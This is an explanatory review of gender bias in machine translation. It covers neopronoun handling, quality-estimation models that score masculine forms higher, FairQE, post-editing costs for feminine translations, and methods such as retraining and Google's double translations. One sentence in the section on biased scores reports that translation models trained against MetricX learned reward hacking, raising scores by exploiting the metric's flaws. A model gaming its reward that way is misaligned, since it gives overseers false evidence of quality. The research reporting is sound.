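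H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 if all the translations have the same gender and 1 if they are evenly split. It should be 0 for "he" and "she" and close to 1 for "they".

One sentence is about a mechanic who calls to say that "she had completed the repair". OPUS-MT made the mechanic a woman in 43 of its 128 Spanish translations, which gives an entropy of about 0.92 if the other 85 were masculine. With either "he" or "they", every translation was masculine, so the entropy was 0. The mechanic's gender therefore varied across translations when the English specified a woman, but not when "they" left the gender open.

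For the main comparison, the researchers used a broader measure based on how similar the 128 complete translations are to one another. This measure also reflects gender in verbs and adjectives, which matters in Russian. The table shows the average uncertainty for sentences with "he" or "she", then for sentences with "they".

| Language | OPUS-MT | M2M100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 → 1.12 | 1.79 → 1.45 |
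| French | 1.79 → 1.43 | 3.22 → 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 → 2.16 | 2.05 → 2.28 |
| Russian | 1.56 → 1.68 | 1.83 → 2.29 |

In Spanish and French, the numbers fall from left to right when they should rise. These are also the languages in which the models most often got the gender right after "he" or "she". So a system can follow a gender cue fairly well and still be too confident when there isn't one.

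The Ukrainian and Russian results go in the expected direction, but not necessarily because of gender. "They" can also be plural, which gives a system more ways to translate the sentence, and the broader measure counts all of that variation as uncertainty.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a version of OPUS-MT altered to weaken the link between professions and gender. In Ukrainian, the mechanic in the sentence with "she" was a woman in 72 of 128 cases before the alteration and in all 128 after it. But the mechanic in the sentence with "they" also went from always being a man to always being a woman, which a test using only "he" and "she" would not have shown.

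Anyone who follows the generic masculine convention would reject an even split as the ideal. Uncertainty is still useful, because a system that detects it could ask the user which gender to use or offer both versions. OPUS-MT and M2M100 are small models from around 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on the leading models of 2026.

### Bias or rarity

Many of the errors with new pronouns probably have little to do with attitudes to gender. Neopronouns are rare in training data. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) shows that language models also tend to split them into fragments, while processing "she" as a single unit, and links this splitting to the models' mistakes. In the test by Lauscher and colleagues, translations were least grammatical with the emoji pronoun, which is hard to attribute to prejudice.

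*MISGENDERED* (2023), which tested language models only in English, found that they used neopronouns somewhat better after seeing a few examples. This also suggests that the models were unfamiliar with neopronouns. *An Updated Evaluation on Nonbinary Pronoun Handling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports notable improvement in newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.

A control swap would help here too. If an invented name in the same position damaged the translation as much as "xe" did, the pronoun's rarity would be enough to explain the damage. Lauscher and colleagues didn't try this.

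A pronoun's rarity explains why a system mistranslates it, but not why the errors favor one gender. Lauscher and colleagues also translated 48 Danish sentences, some containing the new gender-neutral pronoun "hen", into English. The three services never translated "hen" as "they", its obvious English equivalent, and chose "he" about 72% of the time. The services may not have recognized "hen", but choosing "he" so often reflects the masculine default.

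Rarity is an even less likely explanation for the Bengali results, because "shey" is an everyday word. When Ghosh and Caliskan had ChatGPT translate sentences about 50 occupations into English, it always used "he" for 29 of them, including doctor and engineer, and always "she" for 11, including nurse. It never used "they". When the sentence said that the person also cooked breakfast before work, ChatGPT used "she" even for the doctor.

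More examples of "xe" in the training text should therefore reduce errors caused by the pronoun's rarity, but a system may still output "he" in uncertain cases.

### Disagreement about the right translation

People disagree about what even a perfect system should write. The French dictionary Le Robert now includes "iel", but the Académie française, which issues recommendations on French usage, still treats the masculine as neutral. Writers who avoid the masculine spell the word for a teacher in several ways, including "enseignant.e", "enseignant/e" and "enseignantE". For Italian, *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that no complete set of rules exists for the new endings, so the researchers had to work out some forms themselves.

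The people most affected don't agree either. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 44 people, mostly through LGBTQ+ groups, about how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was to use a pronoun in the other language that expresses the same identity, but many preferred to avoid pronouns or copy the original one. When German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", some repeated Liam's name, some wrote "die Person" (the person), some left the pronoun out and some used the new pronoun "dey".

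Professional translators vary just as much. Savoldi and colleagues asked three translators per language for gender-neutral versions of the same sentences. All three produced the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time. Neutral wording can also change the meaning slightly. One Spanish version turns "Pensioners are in favour" into "There are pensioners who are in favour", which is a weaker claim.

Defenders of the traditional masculine can point to such examples, and most readers already know the convention. The main argument against it is that readers don't take it as neutral. *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which masculine nouns made people think mainly of men.

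This disagreement affects the scores. *FairTranslate* compares each inclusive translation with a reference that uses one particular set of French forms, so a good translation that avoids gender in another way loses BLEU points. Part of the gap between the male and inclusive scores therefore comes from the choice of reference.

Di Natale and colleagues had people judge whether a German translation was neutral, but they still had to settle disputed cases. They counted "Kundschaft" (customers) as neutral but "Schülerschaft" (student body) as masculine, because it contains "Schüler", the masculine word for students. They also counted "man" (one) as masculine, although some guidelines consider it neutral.

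By these standards, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The researchers asked both models for non-binary translations of Italian phrases that name men and women separately, such as "il lavoratore o la lavoratrice" (the male or female worker). R1 produced a non-binary German wording in 67.1% of cases and V3 in 44.3%.

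## Automatic quality scores that change with gender

Scores such as BLEU compare a machine translation with a human one, but most machine-translated text has no human translation. Quality estimation needs only the source text and the machine translation. Developers use it to score millions of sentences that nobody has time to read, so a preference for one gender in the scores could affect the systems they build.

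To look for such a preference, researchers keep the source sentence the same, change only the gendered words in its translation and compare the two translations' scores. If the source leaves the gender open, the scores should be equal. If it contains a gender cue, the translation with the matching gender should score higher. In an early test from *ACES* (2022), the German source has "die Bäckerin" (a female baker) and the English translations have "the female baker" or "the male baker".

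### How quality estimation works

A quality estimation model is a function:

QE(s, h) = a

Here s is the source, h is the translation and a is the score. CometKiwi is a widely used family of models trained to match human ratings of translations. A language model processes both texts, and an added component turns the result into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Google's MetricX works in much the same way but estimates errors, from 0 (none) to 25. GEMBA prompts a general language model, such as GPT-4o, to rate the translation from 0 to 100.

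Developers use such scores to remove bad sentence pairs from training text collected on the web. They also use them for reranking, in which a system writes many translations of one sentence and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different outputs and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward.

### Two scores for the same adventurers

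Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, give an English sentence in which someone has to think about "telling all those adventurers". One Spanish translation has the masculine "todos esos aventureros" and the other has the feminine "todas esas aventureras". The rest is identical. An ordinary scoring model gave the masculine version 0.7605 and the feminine version 0.7467. The usual measure is the ratio of the two:

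QE(s, feminine) / QE(s, masculine) = 0.7467 / 0.7605 = 0.982

The feminine version therefore scored 1.8% lower, although the English doesn't say whether the adventurers are men or women.

Equal scores may not be the right standard here, because the masculine plural can include women and a careful human rater might also prefer it. Sentences about one person are a fairer test, because both versions add information that the source lacks.

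### Eleven scoring models in eight languages

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study of this problem, *Watching the Watchers*. They tested 11 scoring models on professional translations from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Many of the sentences came from MT-GenEval, the Wikipedia test by Currey and colleagues. To leave the gender open, Zaranis and colleagues removed the earlier sentence that revealed it.

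All the models except MetricX in German gave the masculine versions significantly higher scores on average. Larger models weren't fairer, and within the CometKiwi family the bias toward the masculine grew with size.

Jang and colleagues repeated the test in six languages, partly with newer models. CometKiwi 22 scored feminine versions 0.6% lower in German and 2.2% lower in French, while the larger CometKiwi 23 XL scored them 9.7% lower in French. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored feminine versions 2.3% to 3.4% lower when asked to list and weigh the translation errors. Nobody seems to have published such a test of the leading models of late 2026.

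These are averages, and individual sentences vary widely. For CometKiwi 22 in Spanish, the standard deviation of the ratio was about twice the average gap, so the feminine version probably scored higher in a fair number of sentences.

The next test used sentences that state the gender, such as one that begins "In her thirties". An error means the version with the wrong gender scored at least as high as the correct one. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the eight languages. The last two columns are for texts where the gender cue comes in the previous sentence.

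| Model | Errors, cue in the sentence | Errors on women per error on men | Errors on men, earlier cue | Errors on women, earlier cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 32% | 25% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 9% | 19% |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 11% | 45% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 17% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 79% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 24% | 61% |

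Mistral 7B shows why both tests are necessary. It had one of the smallest preferences for the masculine when the text left the gender open, mainly because it often gave both versions the same score. In the texts with an earlier cue, 85% of its scores were ties. A scoring model that ignored gender completely would pass the first test perfectly but fail every item in the second.

The figures in the third column are less reliable than they look, because the better models made few errors in any one language. For example, CometKiwi 23 XXL's ratio in German was 0.286, which two errors on women and seven on men would produce. The gaps in the last two columns are better evidence because errors were much more common there.

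These scoring models normally read one sentence at a time, so Zaranis and colleagues added the earlier English sentence before both the source and the translation. They then tried translating that sentence before adding it. For CometKiwi 22, this cut errors on men from 32% to 10% but raised errors on women from 25% to 28%. The overall error rate fell from 28% to 19%, so that figure alone would not show the increase for women.

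The models also tended to score gender-neutral translations lower than masculine or feminine ones when the English did not specify gender. This comparison is less exact because neutral wording often requires rephrasing part of the sentence.

### Ships' engineers and fashion models

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test in which the source never states the worker's gender. Its English texts cover every occupation in an international classification of jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into 11 languages with the worker as one gender, then rewrote the translation for the other. It also translated the English into Turkish and Finnish to provide two more source languages. The test contains 8,771 texts for each of 33 language pairs.

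The test covered ten scoring models, most of them entries in the 2025 WMT competition. Changing the gender moved CometKiwi 22's score by 0.010 on average and MetricX-25's by 0.62 points. These averages count changes in either direction, so they show how sensitive a score is to the changed words, not which gender scores higher. Replacing some other word might have moved the scores just as much, but the test included no such swap as a control. Texts with more gendered words produced larger differences, which general sensitivity to word changes would also explain.

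The differences between occupations are better evidence of bias, because general sensitivity wouldn't follow gender stereotypes. The masculine version had its largest average advantage for ships' engineers, network technicians and plumbers, and the feminine version had its largest for fashion models, childcare workers and midwives.

The scoring models also showed different kinds of bias. MetricX-25-QE seems mostly to follow stereotypes, since its masculine advantage for ships' engineers was about as large as its feminine advantage for fashion models. Polycand-2 has something closer to a masculine default. It gave masculine versions higher scores even for midwives and nurses, and for nine of the ten occupations in which feminine versions did best overall.

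Filandrianos and colleagues also express each difference as a percentage of the range of a model's scores, but these percentages don't work well for comparing models. UvA-MT's average difference is 104% of its range, which should be impossible. UvA-MT scored only translations from English, so it may also partly explain why differences appeared larger for translations from English than from Turkish or Finnish.

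The Icelandic results have a more basic problem. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) points out that Icelandic normally uses masculine nouns for women's occupations too. Many feminine versions in the test contain invented nouns, while others just put "Frú" (Mrs.) in front of the usual word for professor. A good scoring model should give an invented word a lower score. Among translations from English, Icelandic had the largest average difference of the 11 languages, but some of that difference probably comes from these flaws in the test.

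### FairQE: scoring the other versions too

Jang and colleagues' system, FairQE, runs part of this experiment every time it scores a translation. GPT-4.1 mini looks for gender cues, writes versions of the translation with other genders, and uses them as context when it rates the original. An ordinary model such as CometKiwi 22 scores both the original and these versions.

FairQE then calculates a bias value, b. If the source leaves the gender open, b is the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary scores. If the source states the gender, b is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender beats one with the right gender, or zero if none does. The final score mixes the two ratings:

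w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

final score = w × (GPT-4.1 mini's rating) + (1 − w) × (ordinary score)

If all versions get the same ordinary score, w is 0 and that score is used unchanged. The more their scores differ, the more weight GPT-4.1 mini's rating gets.

In the adventurers example, GPT-4.1 mini rated both translations 95 out of 100, or 0.95. If b were just 0.0138, the difference between the two ordinary scores, then w would be 0.065. The feminine version would rise to 0.760 and the masculine version to 0.773, so the gap would hardly shrink.

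In fact, GPT-4.1 mini found a gender cue in the feminine version but not in the masculine one. FairQE therefore left the masculine score at 0.7605 and raised the feminine score to 0.8420, which reversed the gap and made it about six times as large. The formula gives 0.8420 only if b is about 0.18, so FairQE had probably also written a third version, perhaps a gender-neutral one, that scored very badly.

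Jang and colleagues present this as a failure, though the overall results were better. With CometKiwi 22, the average ratio across six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994. When the source stated the gender, the share of Hindi pairs in which the correct version scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. In Arabic and German, where that share was already at least 95%, it rose by less than three percentage points. But with CometKiwi 23 XL, the German ratio moved further from equality, from 0.991 to 1.022.

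FairQE's scores also correlated better with human ratings of English-to-German translations than CometKiwi 22's did, averaging 0.812 instead of 0.743. The improvement may have little to do with gender, because GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 0.830 when asked to find and weigh the errors.

The extra work costs about $0.00095 per translation. That is trivial for a single document, but developers who compare 128 candidate translations for each of 10,000 sentences would pay about $1,200 for each language pair.

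### From a biased score to a biased system

A small difference in scores can have a large effect when a developer reranks candidate translations and keeps only the one with the highest score. If two candidates differ only in gender and the masculine one always scores higher, it will be selected every time, whether its lead is 10% or 0.1%. In practice, candidates usually differ in other ways, which weakens the effect.

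Filtering can also enlarge a difference in scores, because many translations score close to the cutoff. Zaranis and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.8 with CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian versions in their test but only 63% of the feminine versions of the same sentences. If a collection had two masculine sentences for every feminine one, this filter would raise the masculine share from 67% to 70%.

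The researchers also measured the effect of reranking. TowerInstruct generated 50 translations of each English sentence that did not specify gender, in six languages, and a scoring model selected one. The researchers counted how often the result matched the feminine reference and subtracted how often it matched the masculine one, so 0 would mean balance. The figure was −45.7 without reranking, −46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and −43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL.

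Zaranis and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that a biased score can make the imbalance worse. Almost all of the imbalance was there before reranking, and reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it, even though that model favors the masculine more strongly than CometKiwi 22 when the gender is open. Choosing at random from the 50 translations would have been a useful control, since a varied set of candidates may contain more feminine forms than a system's usual output.

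It remains an inference that a metric's gender preference passes to the models trained with it. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of translation models whose training relied heavily on MetricX. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each source text, and Google used MetricX to select the best ones as training examples. MetricX then served as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. Another reward compared the model's output with the translations that MetricX had helped select, so any gender preference in MetricX could have influenced both rewards. The report describes no gender test in its evaluations.

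The training improved the largest model's MetricX score by 0.95 points, from 4.04 to 3.09. In the test by Filandrianos and colleagues, changing only the gender changed the score from MetricX-25, a later version, by 0.62 points on average. The comparison is rough because the texts and versions differ, but it suggests that gender could affect a model trained with such a reward.

*Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that other faults in MetricX lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of translating better. Nobody seems to have shown the same for gender bias. A direct test would train the same system twice, once with an ordinary score and once with a gender-balanced one, and compare the translations.

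MetricX 23 XL scored the correct version higher in 88% of pairs with a cue in the sentence, so training on a score like this could teach a model to follow "she" more reliably. It could also strengthen the masculine default where there is no cue. TowerPlus shows both patterns, although there is no evidence that quality scores caused them.

### When a learned score finds no gap

These results also affect studies that compare the quality of translations about men and women. The problem does not apply to the small differences that Murillo and colleagues found in translation into Basque, because they used scores that count matching text and edits. *FairTranslate* relies partly on COMET, a learned score, and considers it more nuanced than BLEU. For occupations with a balance of men and women, its inclusive translations scored up to 11% lower in BLEU but only 4% lower in COMET. COMET may be better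 at accepting different wordings, or it may miss some of the gender errors.

Learned scores can easily fail to reflect such errors. When the gender cue was in an earlier sentence, GPT-4o scored the wrong version at least as high as the right one in 61% of the texts about women. In those cases, a system that translates many women as men would not get a lower score for the mistake, and its translations about women could appear as good as those about men.

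The opposite problem, a penalty for correct feminine translations, seems smaller. When the sentence stated the gender, correct translations about women scored between 1.2% lower and 0.3% higher than those about men, depending on the scoring model. This penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in a learned score, but finding no gap means little unless someone has also checked the gender of the words. COMET may do better than the models tested because it also uses a human reference with the correct gender, but Zaranis and colleagues tested only scoring without references.

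## What wrong gender costs the people who correct it, and what has been done

If a machine translates a woman's biography into Italian as though she were a man, she has to correct it or pay someone else to, however well the translation scores. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much more work it takes to correct a translation for a woman than for a man. They also reviewed 105 earlier papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved human participants, mostly as judges of the output rather than users.

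### Correcting for a woman and for a man

The 88 participants corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, but 14 were Italian high-school students. Each test had 250 sentences. Different people corrected each sentence for a woman and for a man, and everyone did both equally often. The researchers asked for light post-editing, which means fixing only what is essential.

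In most of the tests, the English did not indicate the person's gender, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor", and the instructions specified it. One test used minimal pairs with a gender cue, such as "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore" and the same sentence with "He". The table gives the total time in hours and minutes, and the number of edits per 100 words.

| Text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
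|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia with a cue, Italian | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| TED talks, no cue, Italian | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, Italian | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, Spanish | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, German | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, Italian (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

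On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long to correct as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. Savoldi and colleagues write "four times", but their averages give the lower figure. Participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences in the feminine version and only 64 in the masculine version.

The difference in time is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted zero time for sentences that needed no correction, most of them masculine, although someone still had to read and approve them. If approving a sentence takes ten seconds, the averages would be about 2:32 and 1:39, and the feminine versions would have taken roughly 50% longer instead of 116%. Counting zero time for these sentences doesn't affect the edit counts.

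Savoldi and colleagues also report that the gap was wider for the students in percentage terms, though the extra time spent on the feminine versions was about the same, at 98 minutes for the students and 101 for the professionals. The students' percentage was higher because they did less other editing than the professionals. They fixed the gendered words and left nearly everything else unchanged, so their figures are a fairly clean measure of the work that gender alone creates.

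Even in the test with gender cues, which is the closest to a pronoun swap, the feminine versions took 36% longer to correct and needed 58% more edits. Participants changed 142 of the sentences about women and 83 of those about men. In the other tests, a masculine translation was a mistake only when someone specified a woman, so the extra work came from the masculine default.

Every sentence in the experiment had at least one word whose gender mattered. That is realistic for a biography or a CV, but most texts would need less correction. Google Translate was also the only system tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with systems from 2025 or 2026.

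### The price of a feminine translation

Translation agencies often pay for post-editing as a share of their normal rate, which Savoldi and colleagues put at €0.09 a word for English to Italian. Under one common scheme, the share is 35% if the translator makes fewer than 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20 edits. Across the three Italian tests with professionals, the average was 10.92 edits for the feminine versions and 4.60 for the masculine ones. A text of 1,000 words would therefore cost:

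feminine: 1,000 × €0.09 × 0.40 = €36.00

masculine: 1,000 × €0.09 × 0.35 = €31.50

The woman pays €4.50 more, or 14%. For 5,629 words, the average length of the three sets, Savoldi and colleagues calculate €202.63 and €177.30.

This result depends on where the price steps fall, since 10.92 is only just over the limit. If each set were priced separately, only the Wikipedia sentences without a gender cue would cost more in the feminine. The other two sets, including the one with gender cues, would cost the same for both genders.

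Many agencies instead agree on a price per word in advance. The customer then pays €177.30 either way, and the translator isn't paid for the extra time. By the recorded times, the feminine versions took 71 minutes longer on average. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that this pricing could tempt translators to correct less than they should, but they didn't test whether it does.

They tested whether an ordinary bias score would have predicted the extra work. For each sentence, they compared the difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the differences in edits and time. The correlations were −0.19 and −0.18. They should be negative, because a higher BLEU score indicates a better translation and more edits indicate a worse one, but −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. COMET was an even worse predictor.

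Part of the reason is that BLEU is a crude measure for a single sentence. Effort is also hard to predict, and even the number of edits correlated only 0.54 with the time taken. The study tested just one translation system, so it can't show whether switching to a system with a better bias score would save people work. Developers would probably care more about that than about individual sentences.

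### Misrepresentation, worse service and lost opportunities

*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of harm that wrong gender can do. A translation that turns a female doctor into a man misrepresents her and can make the writer appear to endorse a stereotype. People who have to fix such errors get a worse service than people who don't. Someone may also lose money or an opportunity, for instance if another program makes a decision based on the faulty translation.

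The evidence for these harms is uneven. Researchers have counted wrong genders in many thousands of translations, but claims about how these errors affect the people described rest mostly on argument. The post-editing experiment measured the worse service directly. The financial losses it reports were calculated from a price list, as nobody in the experiment paid more for a feminine text. Lost opportunities remain hypothetical in both papers.

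Neither paper reports a mistranslated pronoun that caused a medical error or changed the outcome of a court case or hiring decision. Such cases could easily go unnoticed. For example, if a translated reference calls a female applicant "he", the employer might think she sent the wrong document, and she would never learn why she didn't get an interview.

### Two translations instead of one

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations, as Johnson (2018) describes in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. It did this for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. For "O bir doktor", users saw both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor".

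A program first checked whether the Turkish left the gender open. The translation model then produced feminine and masculine versions, and a final step compared them. If they differed in anything except gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, Google showed only its default translation. This step is much like the comparison in a pronoun swap, but it is meant to keep unrelated changes from reaching users. Because it was so strict, users saw both versions for only about 60% of the sentences that qualified.

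Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, describes a simpler method for translation into English. The system translates the sentence once, and a second model rewrites the result for the other gender. Because the second model starts from the finished English, the two versions are less likely to differ in anything but gender. Google used this method for Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish. In Turkish, it removed 95% of the cases in which the system chose a gender itself, up from 60% with the old method. Google also added support for sentences translated from English into Spanish, its most popular language pair at the time.

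Current coverage is hard to determine because Google's help page doesn't list the languages. According to the page in June 2026, both versions were available for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in "fewer". Google had named five language pairs for sentences by 2020. In April 2026, it reported that Google Translate supported more than 60,000 possible pairs and had over a billion users a month. A newer feature offers alternative wordings and lets users ask questions about them, but Sheets (2026), a Google product manager, presents it as a way to get help with tone and idioms.

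In February 2025, Google still gave a stereotyped translation of the Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse, five years after it had started offering both masculine and feminine versions for Finnish. The problem may have been that the text mentions two people, so covering every combination of genders would take four versions.

Double translations can't help when a system ignores a pronoun. Google offers them only if the source leaves the gender open, and an English sentence that calls a farmer "she" specifies it. The user gets a single translation, and if it has the masculine "il contadino", nothing on the screen suggests that a feminine version exists. In the post-editing experiment, a second version could have saved much of the work on sentences without a gender cue, but none of the 47 extra minutes that participants spent editing sentences about women whose gender the English had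 stated.

Chatbot users can say that the text is about a woman, but as Savoldi and colleagues point out, they first have to know that there is a problem. Telling the chatbot may not be enough, either. Stating the person's gender helped Gemma 3 only a little on the Wikipedia sentences, though flaws in the scoring may partly explain why the improvement was small.

### Retraining on 388 sentences

A developer could instead try to make the system itself follow the pronoun. The obvious way is to balance the training text, but that is a huge job. Saunders and Ullmann report in *Online translators are sexist* that in one collection of 17.2 million English–German sentence pairs, the masculine "der Ingenieur" (engineer) was 75 times as common as "die Ingenieurin". Changing an engineer's gender in German also means changing every word that agrees with the noun.

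Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, gave three finished translation models extra training on a balanced set of 388 sentences. The sentences all followed one pattern, and each of 194 professions appeared twice, as in "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". The extra training took minutes on a single graphics processor.

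For comparison, they swapped the genders in sentences from the original training text. The next table shows gender accuracy on WinoMT and, after the slash, the BLEU score on ordinary text.

| Model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Original text plus swapped copies | 64.0% / 42.5 | 52.8% / 27.7 | 48.3% / 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
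| 388 sentences, full training | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences with a penalty | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Original translation, gender chosen by the fully retrained model | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

The swapped text probably did so little because the original models had translated it, adding their own gender errors to the new training examples. The 388 sentences worked far better. Accuracy also rose in all three languages when the training set shared no professions with WinoMT, so the models hadn't just memorized the job titles.

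But the more the models learned from these sentences, the worse they became at everything else. German lost more than six BLEU points with full training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Saunders and Byrne tried two ways to limit it. The first adds a penalty for changing the model too much:

L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

L is the model's error on the new sentences, θⱼ is one of the numbers that make up the model, and θⱼ* is that number's original value. Fⱼ estimates how much ordinary translation depends on θⱼ, so the most important numbers change least. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

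The second method leaves the original model unchanged. It takes that model's translation, lists every version with different gender endings, and selects the one the retrained model scores as most probable. Since the other words stay the same, quality hardly drops. The method also works on the output of a commercial service, without access to the underlying system. It raised Google Translate's 2019 accuracy from 59.4% to 80.0% in German and from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish.

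These gains looked much less impressive a few months later, when Saunders and colleagues checked the other person in each sentence. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, and the sentence doesn't give the designer's gender. WinoMT checks only the developer. After the retraining, translations also matched the designer's gender to the pronoun more often, by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish, and they did so more often than for the developer.

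The models had apparently learned to give everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender, which is unsurprising because each of the 388 sentences they learned from had only one person in it. This raises WinoMT scores without making the models any better at working out whom "she" refers to. Minimal Pair Accuracy would not detect the problem either, because a system that translated everyone as female after "she" and male after "he" would get a perfect score.

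Saunders and colleagues then trained their system on sentences about two people of different genders, such as a trainer and a choreographer who "finished the work", with a gender tag after each noun. When the right person was tagged in the WinoMT sentences, accuracy was 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, and the tag had almost no effect on the other person's gender. When a language model placed the tags, accuracy was 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish, and the effect on the other person was somewhat larger.

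Without any tags, accuracy fell to 57.5% and 47.9%, slightly below that of the original models. The retrained models could follow tags but were no better at using the pronoun without them, so another program or a person has to work out the gender and add the tags.

Other researchers have since used more varied material. The 2021 survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* describes retraining on balanced sentences from real text, mixed with general text to reduce forgetting. Instruction tuning has also made some newer models much better at following pronouns. Tests of these methods should cover the second person too.

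### Correcting verbs in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

In speech translation, the speaker's voice is another clue to gender. "I went" is "gaya" in Hindi if a man is speaking and "gayi" if a woman is, but translation systems often use the masculine for both. In September 2026, researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore presented a tool called HGAST, which corrects such verbs in translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati.

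HGAST works on an existing system's output, so the system needs no retraining. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps. The tool estimates the speaker's gender from the voice, then identifies the verb form the sentence needs. A language model substitutes that form, choosing only from verified words, and a final check confirms that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged.

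The tool's accuracy for female speakers was up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi, according to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026). These results are excellent only if accuracy for male speakers also stayed high, since a tool that made every verb feminine would score 100% for women.

The tool addresses a different problem from the pronoun swap. "I" doesn't indicate gender, so the translation system hasn't missed any information in the English words. If a woman says "He went", the verb should stay masculine regardless of her voice.

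A speaker's voice is also an unreliable guide to how they want to be described. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* warns that relying on it can be unsuitable or even harmful for some users. For example, a tool meant to prevent misgendering might use masculine verbs for a transgender woman with a low voice. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues likewise say that systems can misgender speakers by making assumptions based on their voices, as well as by defaulting to the masculine. Systems could avoid guessing by letting users state their gender.

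The same objection applies to a method that builds the correction into the translation system. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), a language model corrects the training translations to fit each speaker's gender. The speech system then trains on the corrected translations and learns to choose the right forms from the audio alone.

Hindi grammar also limits when a verb can be changed to match the speaker's gender. In the past tense, a verb with an object usually agrees with the object, not with the person who acts. "I read the newspaper" is "maine akhbar padha" for men and women alike, because "akhbar" (newspaper) is masculine. Changing "padha" to the feminine "padhi" for a female speaker would introduce an error, so HGAST has to examine the sentence before changing the verb.

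A correct Hindi translation can lose a gender that the English states. Hindi uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She read the newspaper" and "He read the newspaper" both become "usne akhbar padha". *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) argues that readers should still be able to recover the gender in such cases. A translator can't show it by correcting the verb, and adding a word such as "woman" may make the sentence sound less natural.
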